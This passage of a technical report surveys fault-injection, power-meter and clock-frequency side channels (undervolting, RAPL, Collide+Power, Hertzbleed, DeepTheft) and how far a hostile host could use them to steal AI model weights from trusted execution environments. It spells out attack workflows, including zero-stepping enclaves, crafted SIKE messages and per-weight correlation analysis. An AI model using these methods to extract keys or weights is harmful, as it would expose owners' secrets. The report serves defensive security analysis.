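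So far these experiments have targeted programs running without an operating system, rather than TEEs. The attacks also require a chip that combines a processor with an FPGA that customers are allowed to program. Providers can scan FPGA designs for suspicious circuits before loading them, but scanners block some legitimate designs and miss unfamiliar attacks. Sensors can detect a voltage drop and cut off the circuit causing it in time to prevent a crash, but not in time to prevent a computing error, which happens earlier in the drop. They can still warn the system that an error may have occurred.

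### Making programs tolerate faults

If weight owners can't control the voltage, they can try to write programs that detect errors. This protects against faults from any source, including a device on the motherboard, but it can take a lot of extra computation.

Minefield, a compiler extension by Kogler, Gruss and Schwarz, places trap instructions throughout an enclave's code. These instructions tend to fail early under low voltage, so a wrong result is a sign that someone may be undervolting the processor. According to Le Gonidec and colleagues, stopping 99% of these attacks added 148.4% to the running time in the tested cases and 50–150% to the size of the code. At about two and a half times the normal running time, a company serving a large model might have to buy more than twice as many processors to do the same work. Minefield also depends on how Intel processors fail, so it may not work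 on other designs.

Hardening only the cryptography adds less overhead. Tao and colleagues compared several defences for AES and found that running the encryption twice added the least, increasing running time by 34.18% and code size by 12.04%. They did not test it against real voltage or clock attacks. If the same fault hit both runs, the results would match and the program would not detect the error. Huang and colleagues instead replaced fault-prone instructions with ones less prone to faults, but some instructions have no substitute, and the fault rate fell by at most about half.

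Random delays can make a fault harder to time. Tang and colleagues expect delays to help against their AES attack, which waited for a fixed time, but less against their signature attack, which monitored the cache to track the program's progress. Murdock and colleagues proposed fault-resistant cryptographic code and compiler changes, though TechCentral.ie's *Remote hackers can modify CPU voltage to steal secrets from Intel SGX* notes that many of their proposals could reduce performance.

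It therefore makes sense to harden the loader, the short piece of code that receives keys, checks signatures and decrypts the weights, and to leave most of the inference code unchanged. The loader runs once each time the model starts, so even doubling its running time would hardly affect the cost of serving the model. Whether this is enough depends on what an attacker could gain by disturbing inference.

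### What faults in inference would give a thief

Inference on a CPU relies on multiplications and vector instructions, which are the operations that fail first. If a GPU does the arithmetic, the attacker has to disturb the GPU instead. The immediate result of these faults is a wrong answer or a crash, which could be useful for sabotage but doesn't reveal the weights.

A wrong answer could reveal some information about the model's weights. Suppose a layer multiplies a secret weight by an input that the attacker knows, and a fault flips the bit worth 8 in the product. The result rises by 8 if that bit was 0 and falls by 8 if it was 1, so the attacker learns one bit of the product. In a real model, many later layers would transform the error, and the attacker might see only a few words of output text.

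Even if every fault revealed one bit of a weight, extracting a large model would take impractically long. A trillion one-byte weights contain eight trillion bits. At one fault every 15 seconds, the upper end of what Chen and colleagues needed on their test machine, extracting them all would take about 3.8 million years. Ten thousand machines working in parallel would still need 380 years. AES is much more vulnerable because its key is tiny and affects the whole output, so one well-placed fault can rule out almost every candidate key.

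The host already stores the encrypted weight file, so stealing the key would be much more efficient. But differential fault analysis requires the attacker to see the output of the disturbed operation. The programs in the AES experiments returned their results to the attacker, whereas a weight loader keeps the decrypted weights inside the TEE. An attacker who disturbed that decryption would not get the pair of outputs needed to work out the key. Signing keys are more exposed because signatures have to leave the TEE.

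Faults might also leak weights in bulk by corrupting memory addresses. Programs often multiply to find an item's position in an array. Murdock and colleagues built an enclave that checked a list of about 530,000 approved software authors, and showed that a faulty multiplication could redirect the lookup to attacker-controlled memory outside the enclave. A fault that redirected a write in the same way could make an enclave copy unencrypted weights into memory that the host can read.

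This would be difficult because compilers usually replace the multiplication with a shift when the size of each item is a power of two, and Murdock and colleagues could not cause errors in shifts. Weights typically occupy one, two or four bytes, so simple lookups would often be safe. Finding the start of a row in a matrix is riskier, because the program may have to multiply the row number by a width that is not a power of two. An attacker would need to find such a multiplication just before a large copy and cause an error in it without crashing the enclave, but a single success could expose far more than one bit.

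## Reading secrets from the processor's power meter

An attacker can read a processor's power meter without causing errors or risking a crash. From 2013 until late 2020, Linux by default let any logged-in user read an Intel processor's energy counters.

### What RAPL measures

Intel introduced RAPL to keep processors within their heat and power limits. To enforce a limit on average power, the processor has to track its energy use, and software can read the figures. Each RAPL counter holds a running total of energy, so a program calculates power by reading the counter twice and dividing the increase by the time in between. Separate counters cover the whole processor package, the cores and the memory chips.

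Early processors with RAPL estimated their energy use from their activity, while later ones measure most of it at the voltage regulator. This change made the counters more useful to attackers. In *PLATYPUS*, Lipp and colleagues could identify instructions, but not differences in the data, on an older processor that used estimates. They could detect both on all eight newer Intel processors they tested, including three server models.

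In the measurements that Lipp and colleagues published, how often the readings updated depended on the counter. The package and memory counters updated every millisecond and the core counter every 50 microseconds, both through the kernel and the ordinary Linux driver. Le Gonidec and colleagues instead attribute this difference to the attacker's privileges. Privileges did help in other ways. Only the kernel could read the core voltage, which updated every 150 microseconds, and only an administrator could silence the other cores, whose energy use Intel's counters include.

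Even the core counter is far too slow and coarse to register a single instruction. On one desktop processor, loading a value from memory used 0.1247 nanojoules and flushing a value from the cache used 0.1129. The counter measures in microjoules, so it can't detect that difference of 0.0118 nanojoules. Over a million repetitions, the difference adds up to 11.8 microjoules, which the counter can detect.

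Repetition also reduces noise. Other programs sometimes add more energy to a reading and sometimes less, so their effect averages out, while the secret affects every reading in the same way. For correlation power analysis, Lipp and colleagues count a correlation as significant only if it exceeds this noise level:

noise level = 4 / √(number of traces)

With 10,000 traces, an attacker can't rely on correlations below 0.04. With a million traces, the limit drops to 0.004.

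### What the meter can tell apart

Lipp and colleagues measured each instruction's energy use 10,000 times in a row and took the median. Most types of instruction used distinguishable amounts of energy, though some overlapped. On a Xeon Silver server processor, for example, an instruction that does nothing, one that adds 1 and one that computes an XOR all used 0.1795 nanojoules. Running the instructions inside an SGX enclave did not hide the differences.

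Energy use also changed with the Hamming weight of the numbers the processor multiplied or shifted, and of the values it loaded from the cache. The effect of loaded values was very small. Lipp and colleagues spent 627 hours (about 26 days) measuring loads of all 256 possible values of one byte on a Xeon. Energy use rose with the Hamming weight and was higher for values whose top bit was 1. Such a measurement can't identify the exact byte, but it rules out many possibilities. A test of fewer values on a laptop processor showed a similar trend after five minutes.

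The source of the data was much easier to identify, because fetching a value from the memory chips uses far more energy than finding it in the cache, and the memory counter clearly showed the difference. A program that leaks secrets through its pattern of cache use can therefore leak them through the power meter too, even if the attacker has no precise timer. Researchers have also used RAPL to recover the architectures of neural networks.

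An ordinary program could also use the meter to find the Linux kernel in memory. Linux places its kernel at one of 512 positions, chosen at random, to make other attacks harder. Lipp and colleagues found the right position in about 20 seconds, and succeeded in all 500 attempts on a quiet machine. When other programs kept the processor half busy, the success rate dropped to 22%, and taking ten times as many measurements raised it to 46%.

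Programs can also use the counters as a covert channel. Two programs on different cores communicated at 18.7 bits per second with an error rate of 0.89%. Oberhuber notes that the Xen hypervisor gave its guests access to RAPL, so two virtual machines on the same server could communicate this way.

### Making an enclave repeat its work

SGX lets the operating system interrupt an enclave at any time. A hostile operating system can set a timer so that the enclave completes exactly one instruction between interrupts, a technique called single-stepping. If the timer fires slightly earlier, the enclave makes no progress and resumes at the same instruction. This is called zero-stepping, and the attacker can repeat it until the energy counter updates.

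The attacker single-steps to an instruction that depends on the secret, zero-steps there while measuring the power, and then moves on. The enclave only has to perform the whole computation once, so limiting how often anyone can call it doesn't necessarily prevent the attack.

Lipp and colleagues first tried this on a small program they wrote, modelled on RSA. To hide the key, the program performed two multiplications for every bit and discarded the second result if the bit was 0. It therefore ran the same number and type of instructions for both values, but the multiplications used different operands, which changed the power consumption. Using core voltage readings, Lipp and colleagues needed 350 measurements per bit to get 99.4% of the bits right, which would take 16.5 minutes for a 2,048-bit key. With the energy counters, they needed at least 40,000 measurements per bit and 23.3 hours.

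Lipp and colleagues next attacked mbed TLS, a widely available encryption library, which they ran inside an enclave and configured to process one key bit at a time. A fixed number of instructions after testing a bit, the program executes a vector instruction if the bit is 1 and an ordinary instruction if it is 0. The vector instruction draws noticeably more power. With one measurement per instruction, they recovered all 509 bits of the private key in 100 minutes.

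The RSA modulus was 512 bits long, much shorter than those in the fault attacks on SGX. Later bits take longer to recover, according to Oberhuber, so a 2,048-bit key would take considerably more than four times as long. The recovery used core voltage, not the energy counters, which matters when assessing Intel's fix.

### Recovering AES keys without special privileges

AES runs the same instructions in the same order for every key, so an attacker has to use correlation power analysis to detect how the data affects power consumption. Lipp and colleagues attacked AES code that used the processor's built-in encryption instructions. In the enclave, this code came from Intel's cryptographic library. They assumed an attacker with no special privileges who could request encryptions and read the energy counters through Linux.

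| Target | Attacker's privileges | Measurements | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES in an SGX enclave, with few calls into the enclave | Ordinary | 2 million traces | 26 hours | All 16 key bytes |
| AES in an SGX enclave, under more realistic conditions | Ordinary | 16 million traces | 277 hours | 12 key bytes, with the other 4 found by trying every combination |
| AES in a Linux kernel module | Ordinary | 4 million traces | 50 hours | 15 key bytes, with the last one ranked second among the guesses |
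| RSA in mbed TLS, in an SGX enclave | Administrator | 1 per targeted instruction | 100 minutes | All 509 key bits |

A single AES encryption usually used too little energy to change the counter, so each trace recorded the total for about 16 million encryptions. In the 26-hour attack, the correlation for the last round of AES was only 0.018, but this was still above the noise level of 0.0028 with two million traces. Under more realistic conditions the correlation fell to 0.0053, so Lipp and colleagues collected eight times as many traces.

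These attacks required encrypting over 500 terabytes of data, since they used two million traces that each covered about 268 megabytes. A loader that decrypts a one-terabyte weight file when the model starts would have to restart more than 500 times to process as much. Even that might not be enough, because the attack needs large amounts of data with fixed or known content. A trace covering millions of different blocks of a weight file would probably average out most of the signal.

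In principle, a hostile operating system could avoid this problem by zero-stepping a single AES instruction. Lipp and colleagues tried this but could not recover the key, possibly because zero-stepping added noise and slowed each measurement. Leakage also varies by processor model, and one of their Core i3 processors leaked less than the Xeon. Still, 26 hours is much shorter than the 17 days that an earlier physical attack on the same AES instructions took with an electromagnetic probe.

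### Measuring power from inside a TrustZone chip

Software can measure a chip's power consumption even without RAPL. Many microcontrollers, the small processors in cars and household devices, contain an analogue-to-digital converter, which turns a voltage into a number. Developers use it to read sensors, but on some chips it can also measure the processor's supply voltage, which changes slightly with the current the chip draws.

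In *On-Device Power Analysis Across Hardware Security Domains*, O'Flynn and Dewar (2019) attacked the SAML11, a microcontroller with TrustZone-M, a version of TrustZone for small devices. The secure world controls an AES accelerator and keeps the key. Code in the normal world starts the chip's analog-to-digital converter, asks the secure world to encrypt some data, and saves the voltage readings. The converter takes one reading every 26 clock cycles and an encryption takes about 800 cycles, so each trace contains around 30 useful readings, a level of detail RAPL can't provide.

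With external measuring equipment, O'Flynn and Dewar needed 1,500 traces to recover the whole key. With the built-in converter, they needed about 200,000 when they added an external amplifier, and 160 million on an unmodified development board. At their speed of about 1,100 traces per second, collecting 160 million would take about 40 hours. They expected better analysis could reduce the number to about a million, or 15 minutes of recording.

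O'Flynn and Dewar controlled the converter from the secure world in most of their tests because this was easier to set up. In a separate test, they controlled it from the normal world and still recovered the keys, which confirmed that the attack works across the TrustZone boundary. They used a debugging connection to get the traces off the chip quickly. A remote attacker would have to find another way to process or transmit this much data, and O'Flynn and Dewar acknowledge that a fully remote attack may be impractical. They consider the method more useful to someone with limited physical access, such as a person trying to unlock a car's engine controller without opening it.

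The most direct fix is to assign the converter to the secure world and prevent the normal world from configuring it freely. This takes some effort because ordinary applications often need the converter, and an example configuration in the chip's data sheet assigns it to the normal world. The secure code can also change the key after a limited number of encryptions. Switching the chip to its more efficient voltage regulator added so much noise that 240 million traces did not reveal the full key, but O'Flynn and Dewar consider this an obstacle, not a complete defence.

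The experiment shows that a sensor with no obvious connection to power management can serve as a power meter. It doesn't show that phones with the larger version of TrustZone have the same weakness, and the SAML11 is much too small to run a large language model.

### Collide+Power: reading data as it passes through a cache

The attacks on AES and RSA rely on knowing how an algorithm uses its key. Collide+Power, which Kogler and colleagues published in 2023, instead targets data in shared parts of the memory system, such as caches, regardless of how the program uses that data. It could be a password or a model weight. Le Gonidec and colleagues describe the attack as independent of the processor model.

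The attacker first fills part of the cache with a known value. When the victim's data replaces it, the energy used depends on the number of bits that differ between the two values (the Hamming distance). The attacker then repeats the measurement with every bit of the known value inverted and compares the results.

Suppose the victim's value is 1011. Replacing 1111 with it changes one bit, while replacing 0000 changes three, a difference of two. If the victim's value is 0011 instead, both replacements change two bits, so the difference is zero. Changing one of the victim's bits therefore shifts the difference by two, twice as much as it shifts either measurement alone. Noise that affects both measurements equally also cancels out.

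A few bit changes still use very little energy compared with the rest of the processor, so the attacker has to make the same data collide with known values many times. This limits how much the attacker can read, which makes Collide+Power much better suited to stealing a key that remains in use than to copying a model. For defenders, the main consequence is that hardening the encryption code isn't enough, because data can leak just by moving through the cache.

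### Restricting access to the meter

The simplest fix is to stop ordinary programs from reading the counters. Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting*, the guidance for security advisory INTEL-SA-00389, states that unprivileged software has no explicit need for them. Linux 5.10 made the energy readings available only to the administrator, and administrators of older systems can make the same change by hand. This stops the AES attacks in the table when the attacker is an ordinary user. If the attacker is another customer in a separate virtual machine, the hypervisor decides whether that machine can read the counters. Intel tells hypervisor developers that they may withhold the counters from untrusted guests.

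Neither restriction protects a weight owner from a hostile host, which can simply undo the change to Linux.

Restricting access also makes legitimate monitoring harder. *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025) describes a computing cluster in which ordinary containers (isolated packages of software) can't read RAPL, so the operator has to install a container with extra privileges on every machine to measure energy use. An intruder who took over these containers could read the power meters of the whole cluster.

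The Linux change also applies only to Intel's energy counters. Lipp and colleagues pointed out that other processors have their own power sensors, and that the driver for the Ampere Altra, an Arm server processor, let ordinary programs read that chip's sensors.

### Adding noise to the readings

To protect enclaves from a hostile operating system, Intel issued a microcode update that makes the processor report filtered energy values whenever SGX is on. System software can also turn on the filter without SGX, and nobody can then turn it off until the machine restarts.

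Intel has revised the filter twice:

- In 2020, it replaced the measured values with estimates based on the processor's activity, such as its voltage, frequency and time spent idle. Over one-second intervals, these could differ from the measured values by up to 50%.
- In 2021, it returned to measured values, but added random noise and changed how often the reported energy updates. The error was typically below 2% over one second and 5–15% over a tenth of a second.
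- In 2024, it extended the filter to another counter, which had been available on server processors since the Cooper Lake generation and also reported the energy use of the whole package. On these processors, the noise now increases with power consumption.

The first version protected data in a simple way, since an estimate that doesn't depend on the data can't reveal it. But its estimates were inaccurate, and data centre operators need accurate readings to manage their servers. Intel describes the noise as a better compromise between security and accuracy.

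But noise can't hide a constant difference from an attacker who can take enough measurements. In Intel's example, a program uses 169 joules with one set of data and 171 with another, and the filter reports random values between 165 and 185 joules in both cases. The attacker learns almost nothing from one reading. If the noise is independent each time and adds to the true value, however, averaging 10,000 readings reduces the typical error to about 0.06 joules, which makes the 2-joule difference visible. If the noise reduced the correlation tenfold, the 26-hour AES attack would need about a hundred times as many traces and take about 108 days, which might be long enough to protect a key that changes every week.

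### What still leaks

PowSpectre, a 2024 attack by Chowdhuryy, Zhang and Yao, overcame Intel's noise by measuring the same instructions repeatedly. Le Gonidec and colleagues explain that it used a transient execution attack to make the processor replay the victim's instructions. The attackers could then collect thousands of power measurements, enough to make the noise ineffective. An effective fix would therefore also have to limit repetition. Lipp and colleagues had suggested that SGX limit zero-stepping by counting how often an enclave resumes from the same instruction.

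Intel's filter is meant to stop attackers from telling apart two runs of the same instruction with different data, but some attacks also use other differences. Lipp and colleagues could still locate the Linux kernel after installing the 2020 update, with no significant change in their success rate, and Intel had said the update would not stop this attack. The mbed TLS attack similarly relied on a difference between instructions, so a filter that hides only the data might not stop it.

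The filter may not cover the core voltage reading that revealed the mbed TLS key. Le Gonidec and colleagues say the filter randomises the voltage values that software can read, but Intel lists three energy counters, and the core voltage reading isn't one of them. A weight owner would need Intel to clarify this before relying on the filter against a hostile host.

Masking partly protects programs by splitting each secret value into random parts, so that the power used for any one part reveals nothing about the whole. This makes attacks by ordinary users harder, but Lipp and colleagues consider it insufficient for SGX, because a hostile operating system can zero-step through the program and separately measure each instruction that handles a part.

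Intel's filter also leaves the processor's internal power control unchanged, so it doesn't stop attacks that infer power use from clock speed.

### Power meters and confidential virtual machines

Most of the detailed results concern SGX, but a confidential virtual machine also shares its processor's power meter with a host that may be hostile. Unlike Intel's counters, AMD's report the energy use of each core separately, so an attacker can measure the victim's core without noise from the others. Lipp and colleagues distinguished instructions on an AMD EPYC server processor and suggested that similar attacks might work against SEV-SNP.

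Researchers have since used AMD's power reporting interface to attack a confidential virtual machine protected by AMD SEV. *Ditto* (2024), a paper on changing the number of processors assigned to such a machine, cites this 2023 attack, called PwrLeak. SEV is a family of protections that includes SEV-SNP, and an attack on one version may not work on the others.

Lipp and colleagues reported their findings to AMD in June 2020, and AMD registered them as a vulnerability. At the time, only administrators could read AMD's counters on Linux, because the driver that gave ordinary users access supported only Intel processors. That restriction evidently did not hold everywhere, because *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes Prefetch+Power, an attack in which an ordinary program used RAPL on AMD processors to learn about the layout of protected memory.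 Limiting the counters to administrators would stop that program, but not a host attacking its customer's virtual machine.

Intel TDX uses the same filtered energy values as SGX, so the host doesn't see the raw counters. The filtering slows attacks, but the host can try to compensate by taking more measurements, as PowSpectre did, or by using readings from the board management controller, which Intel treats as out of scope.

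## Reading secrets from changes in clock speed

A processor adjusts its clock speed according to its power use, so an attacker with a timer can learn something about that power use without a meter. The attack works even against code written to resist timing attacks.

### From data to elapsed time

*Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) explains the control loop behind the leak. At regular intervals, the processor averages its recent power use and compares the result with a limit. If the average is too high, the processor lowers its maximum clock frequency until the average is within the limit. Intel processors have a long-term limit, averaged over tens of seconds, and a higher short-term limit, averaged over a few milliseconds. A separate limit applies to electrical current, and AMD processors have similar controls.

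In *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022) observed this on an Intel desktop processor with a nominal power of 65 W. Under a heavy workload on all cores, the clock ran at 4.5 GHz for about eight seconds while the processor drew more than 65 W. The clock then dropped and alternated between 3.9 and 4.0 GHz. A lighter workload ran at full speed for ten seconds before settling between 4.0 and 4.1 GHz.

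The data had a similar but smaller effect. Wang and colleagues ran the same shift instruction on numbers containing 16, 32 or 48 ones. The clock alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz in all three cases, but it spent more time at 4.3 GHz when the number had more ones.

This undermines constant-time programming, the standard defence against timing attacks. Constant-time code runs the same instructions and accesses memory in the same pattern for every secret, so it always takes the same number of clock cycles. But an attacker measures seconds:

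elapsed time = clock cycles / average clock frequency

Suppose a constant-time program takes 4.35 billion cycles. With one key, the processor spends half its time at 4.3 GHz and half at 4.4 GHz, so it averages 4.35 GHz and the program takes one second. With another key, the processor spends 70% of its time at 4.3 GHz and 30% at 4.4 GHz, which lowers the average to 4.33 GHz. The program still takes 4.35 billion cycles, but it finishes 4.6 milliseconds later.

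Liu and colleagues showed that a power limit can turn differences in power into differences in time by running 2.8 billion multiplications with two different operands. When the limit was too high to take effect, both runs took the same time but drew different amounts of power. With an 8 W limit, both runs drew 8 W, and the run with the more power-intensive operand took longer.

These attacks work only if the processor reaches a limit that makes it lower its clock speed. Wang and colleagues could not reproduce their attack on two older Intel processors, which dropped to their base frequency whenever more than one core was active.

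### Hertzbleed: stealing a key over the network

Hertzbleed targeted SIKE, which lets two computers agree on a secret key and was designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Wang and colleagues attacked constant-time versions of SIKE from Cloudflare and Microsoft. The victim server used a permanent 378-bit private key to process messages from anyone.

A single key bit normally affects far too few operations to change the clock speed, so Wang and colleagues crafted messages that made one bit affect most of the computation. An attacker who already knows the earlier bits can build a message that tests whether the next bit differs from the one before it. If it does, the computation produces a zero, and almost everything the server calculates afterwards is also zero. If the two bits are equal, the computation continues with ordinary values. Processing zeros takes less power, so the clock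 runs faster and the server answers sooner when the bits differ.

The attacking computer was on the same network as the server, with an average round trip of 0.688 milliseconds. For each bit, it sent the Cloudflare version 300 copies of the crafted message at once and timed how long the server took to answer them all. A time of 660.2 milliseconds or less meant the bits differed, and 662.5 milliseconds or more meant they were the same. The gap was about a third of one per cent, so the attacker repeated each measurement 400 times and took the median.

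Each message depends on the bits already recovered, so a wrong guess would make every later message useless. The attack therefore rechecked earlier bits if 40 in a row showed no speedup. It found the last 14 bits by trying every combination instead of measuring them.

Wang and colleagues recovered the full key from the Cloudflare version in 36 hours and from the Microsoft version in 89 hours. They didn't change the server's power settings or run any software on it, but they needed a server that would process hundreds of hostile messages at once with the same key. The attack also depended on a mathematical quirk that let one bit control thousands of operations.

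Cloudflare and Microsoft fixed the quirk by rejecting the crafted messages before processing them, which slowed this step by 5% and 11% respectively. Mathematicians later broke SIKE with an unrelated attack, and it is no longer used as a secure method.

### Lowering the power limit against an SGX enclave

A hostile host can lower a server's power limit instead of waiting for the server to reach it. Liu and colleagues at Intel tested this against AES in an SGX enclave. The attacker must set the limit low enough that the processor throttles, but not so low that the clock stays at its minimum whatever the data.

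The researchers set the short-term power limit of a four-core Xeon to 20 W, averaged over two milliseconds. For each trace, the enclave encrypted the same known block of data about ten million times, which took roughly 45 milliseconds in total. Other enclaves did the same work on the remaining cores to strengthen the signal. After 8 million traces, collected over about 100 hours, correlation power analysis recovered 14 of the 16 key bytes, using elapsed time in place of power. An attacker could easily find the other two by testing fewer than eight million combinations, even without knowing which two were wrong.

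SGX made the attack slower but didn't prevent it. On the same machine, the attack recovered the whole key from code outside an enclave in about 25 hours, using fewer than 2 million traces. Liu and colleagues also recovered 14 key bytes from ordinary programs on both a newer Xeon server processor and an AMD desktop processor. These results make an attack on a confidential virtual machine plausible, but they don't demonstrate one.

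The attack also relied on the enclave encrypting an unusually large amount of data, about 160 megabytes per trace and some 1.3 petabytes in total. That is more than twice as much as the 26-hour attack through RAPL needed, so the method is no more practical against a loader that decrypts a weight file once at startup.

An attacker without administrator privileges can't lower the power limit, but can run another program to raise the processor's total power use. Liu and colleagues tried this on an eight-core Intel processor, where AES alone drew about 83 W.

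| Long-term power limit | Extra program running | Did encryption time depend on the data? |
|---|---|---|
| 80 W | No | Yes |
| 110 W | No | No |
| 110 W | Yes | Yes |
| 140 W | Yes | No, because the processor reached 100°C and heat-related throttling hid the signal |

Liu and colleagues did not try to recover a key this way because the long-term limit averages power over about 56 seconds and each trace had to last a second. At that rate, collecting 8 million traces would take about three months. An ordinary customer therefore needs a target that leaks a lot per measurement, such as SIKE, while a hostile host can attack AES.

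### Other cryptography, GPUs and Arm chips

With SIKE no longer in use, it was unclear how many other programs Hertzbleed could threaten. In *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2023), the same group looked for more targets. They recovered a message encrypted with Classic McEliece, another method designed to withstand quantum computers, after communicating with a server on the local network for 17.5 days.

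They also found a leak in BearSSL, a carefully written encryption library, when it signed messages with ECDSA, a common signature algorithm. Each signature uses a temporary secret number. When that number begins with zeros, BearSSL does dummy work that keeps the number of cycles constant but uses less power than real work. The leak appeared on every processor the group tested, including one running in an Intel mode that makes instruction timing independent of data. But the timing differences were tiny, and their implementation of the attack would have needed over 200 days. They did not claim that stealing a key remotely was practical.

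Both operations were too fast to push the processor to its limit on a simple server, so the researchers wrote one that accepted many requests over each connection. They did not claim that any real service worked this way. A hostile host could create the same conditions by lowering the power limit.

Their attack on graphics was more practical. Many processors have an integrated GPU that shares a power budget with the CPU cores, so the CPU may have to slow down when the GPU draws more power. A malicious web page could display another website in a frame, apply a graphics filter to it, and infer the colour of each pixel from the CPU's speed, even though the browser was supposed to keep the two sites separate. The attack recovered between one and three pixels per second on about half a dozen Intel and AMD machines.

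Hot Pixels, independent work by Taneja and colleagues published at about the same time, extended this kind of attack to Arm chips and GPUs. According to the Hertzbleed website, it showed that computations on a GPU can also change the GPU's own clock frequency. Data processed only on a GPU can therefore affect a clock that an attacker can time, which is also a concern for isolated partitions of a single GPU.

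One to three pixels per second is enough to read short text or a number on a screen. It is far too slow to copy a large model, even if an attacker could get as much information from each measurement of its weights.

### Hiding the meter doesn't hide the time

Restricting access to RAPL or adding noise to its readings has no effect on these attacks, because the attacker never uses them.

Some systems also let ordinary programs read the clock frequency directly. Wang and colleagues used this feature on Linux to find the kernel's position in memory in about two minutes, and succeeded in all ten attempts. They also built a covert channel that carried 30 bits per second with an error rate of 0.03%. An administrator could block these readings, but programs could still infer the frequency by timing their own work.

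Removing precise timers from the server wouldn't stop a remote attacker, who can time responses from another machine. The TEE could hold each answer until a fixed deadline, so that a remote attacker would always see the same delay. However, the host could still run its own program on a core that shares the TEE's clock speed and measure how fast that program ran. Denying the host a timer isn't realistic, since an operating system needs one to schedule programs.

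### The vendors' answer

Intel and AMD left the problem to software developers. The Hertzbleed website reports that, to the researchers' knowledge, neither company planned a microcode update, even though Intel's advisory listed all its processors as affected and AMD's listed several desktop, mobile and server models. *New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs* reports that Intel told BleepingComputer that developers should follow its guidance for cryptographic software.

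There are good engineering reasons for this. Liu and colleagues explain that the processor can't run without power and current limits because they keep the hardware safe. Always dropping to the lowest frequency at the limit would stop the leak but severely reduce performance. In their comparison of possible fixes, every hardware or system change that fully closed the channel had major drawbacks, while those with smaller drawbacks only made attacks harder.

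Programmers can use masking against this channel too. Shuffling the order of instructions, another common defence against power analysis, works less well because the processor averages power over milliseconds and the order hardly affects the average. Programmers can also replace a key before an attacker has collected enough traces, but Liu and colleagues note that this usually isn't possible for disk encryption. A weight file that stays encrypted under one key for years has the same problem, unless its owner periodically re-encrypts it under a new key.

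Intel's guidance covers cryptography, so it can help developers write weight loaders. It doesn't cover how to multiply matrices during inference without the weights affecting power use.

The most obvious workaround is to turn off frequency boost, the feature that lets a processor run above its base frequency. When Wang and colleagues did this in an otherwise standard configuration, the clock stayed fixed and the leak disappeared. They don't recommend it, because it slows the processor. Their 65 W processor has a base frequency of 3.0 GHz but ran at about 4.0 GHz under sustained load, so a fixed clock would be about 25% slower. Programs that spend much of their time waiting for memory would slow down less.

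Turning off boost would give a weight owner little security against a hostile host. Intel told BleepingComputer that throttling can leak information even when boost is off. The host can lower the power limit until the processor exceeds it even at its base frequency, and the clock will start to vary again.

### A governor that leaks by working correctly

Suppose a server's power governor keeps the processor within 65 W and always chooses the highest clock frequency that this limit allows. Auditors have checked every line of the governor's code, and attestation proves that the server is running the approved version. The governor has no bugs, and nobody, not even the host, can change its settings.

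Suppose a processor has a power limit of 65 W, and a program running at 4.0 GHz draws exactly 65 W with one key and 2% more with another. The processor's power governor lowers the clock speed on the second run to stay within the limit. That run takes longer, so anyone who can time the program can tell the keys apart.

The auditors can't find the flaw in the code because the governor leaks information even when it works as intended. To treat both keys alike, the governor would have to let the second run exceed the limit or slow down the first run unnecessarily. Adding random noise to its decisions would hide the difference in a single run, but an attacker could average out the noise over many runs.

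Liu and colleagues suggest that it would be better to base the clock speed on an estimate of power that ignores the data. The estimate could use the type of each instruction but not the numbers it processes. This would fully close the channel for constant-time code. Other code could still leak, since different secrets might lead to different instructions and therefore different estimates.

But the governor still has to keep the real power within the limit. If the real power could be 50% higher than the estimate, the governor would have to keep the estimate within two-thirds of the limit. Because power changes roughly with the cube of frequency, the clock would run about 13% slower than necessary whenever the estimate was right. A more accurate power model would need a smaller margin, but it would still have to allow for the data that takes the most power to process.

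## Whether power measurements can reveal a model's weights

An attacker who measures a model's power use may be trying to recover its architecture, its exact weights, or an approximate copy that performs about as well as the original. A neural network may work just as well with thousands of slightly wrong weights, whereas a cryptographic key is useless unless every bit is correct. An approximate copy is therefore enough for a thief who only wants to run the model without paying to train it.

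### The architecture

In *DeepTheft*, Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023) recovered model architectures through RAPL without physical access to the machine. On a Xeon processor, one Docker container ran an image-recognition model while another read the core and memory energy counters a thousand times per second. Linux had already closed the counters to ordinary users, but Docker still let containers read them. Docker's security team acknowledged the problem and scheduled a fix for September 2023. The researchers could also read the counters from a virtual machine rented from Amazon.

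Power readings taken a millisecond apart can't show individual multiplications, but they can show whole layers, which last much longer. A convolutional layer, which slides small grids of weights called kernels across an image, draws power in a different pattern from a pooling layer, which only shrinks the image. Gao and colleagues trained a neural network on 50,000 traces from 10,000 architectures to label each reading with the type of layer that was running. Other networks then estimated each layer's settings, such as kernel size.

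The number of kernels was harder to estimate because it can take so many values. The researchers worked it out from the amount of calculation in the layer:

multiplications = input channels × kernel area × number of kernels × output area × images in the batch

Suppose a layer has 64 input channels, 3 × 3 kernels and a 56 × 56 output. Each kernel then takes about 1.8 million multiplications per image. If the trace suggests 240 million multiplications per image, the layer has about 133 kernels. The attacker assumes that designers choose powers of two, and so rounds this to 128.

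The method recovered the sequence of layers with 99.75% accuracy and the layer settings with a score of 99.60% on 1,152 architectures that were not in the training data. It used one trace per model. Readings of the processor's clock frequency, which needed no special privileges, worked almost as well, with 99.04% accuracy for the sequence of layers.

These figures come from favourable conditions. The researchers collected the training and test traces on the same machine and drew the training and test models from the same mix. About half were variants of VGG and ResNet, two well-known families of image networks, and the rest were randomly generated. Each run processed 64 to 256 images, so each layer spanned more readings. The victim ran in an ordinary container, not a TEE. Intel's filter for SGX and TDX would blur the energy readings, but it doesn't change the clock speed, so a hostile host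 would probably still learn much about the architecture.

Revealing a model's architecture matters more when the model is proprietary and its architecture is a trade secret, since anyone can look up the architecture of an openly released model. An attacker needs to know the architecture before trying to extract the weights, and all the weight attacks below assume that the attacker already does.

### Testing one weight at a time

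The hardware can't add up all of a layer's products of weights and inputs in one step, so it keeps a running sum:

z<sub>i+1</sub> = w<sub>i</sub> · x<sub>i</sub> + z<sub>i</sub>, starting from z<sub>0</sub> = 0

Here w<sub>i</sub> is a weight, x<sub>i</sub> the input it multiplies, and z<sub>i</sub> the sum so far. An attacker who knows the sum so far and the next input can predict the next sum for every possible weight. If the sum is 5 (0101 in binary) and the input is 2, a weight of 1 gives 7 (0111) and changes one bit. A weight of 2 gives 9 (1001) and changes two bits, while a weight of 3 gives 11 (1011) and changes three. The attacker repeats this for many inputs and keeps the weight whose predicted number of bit changes correlates best with the measured power.

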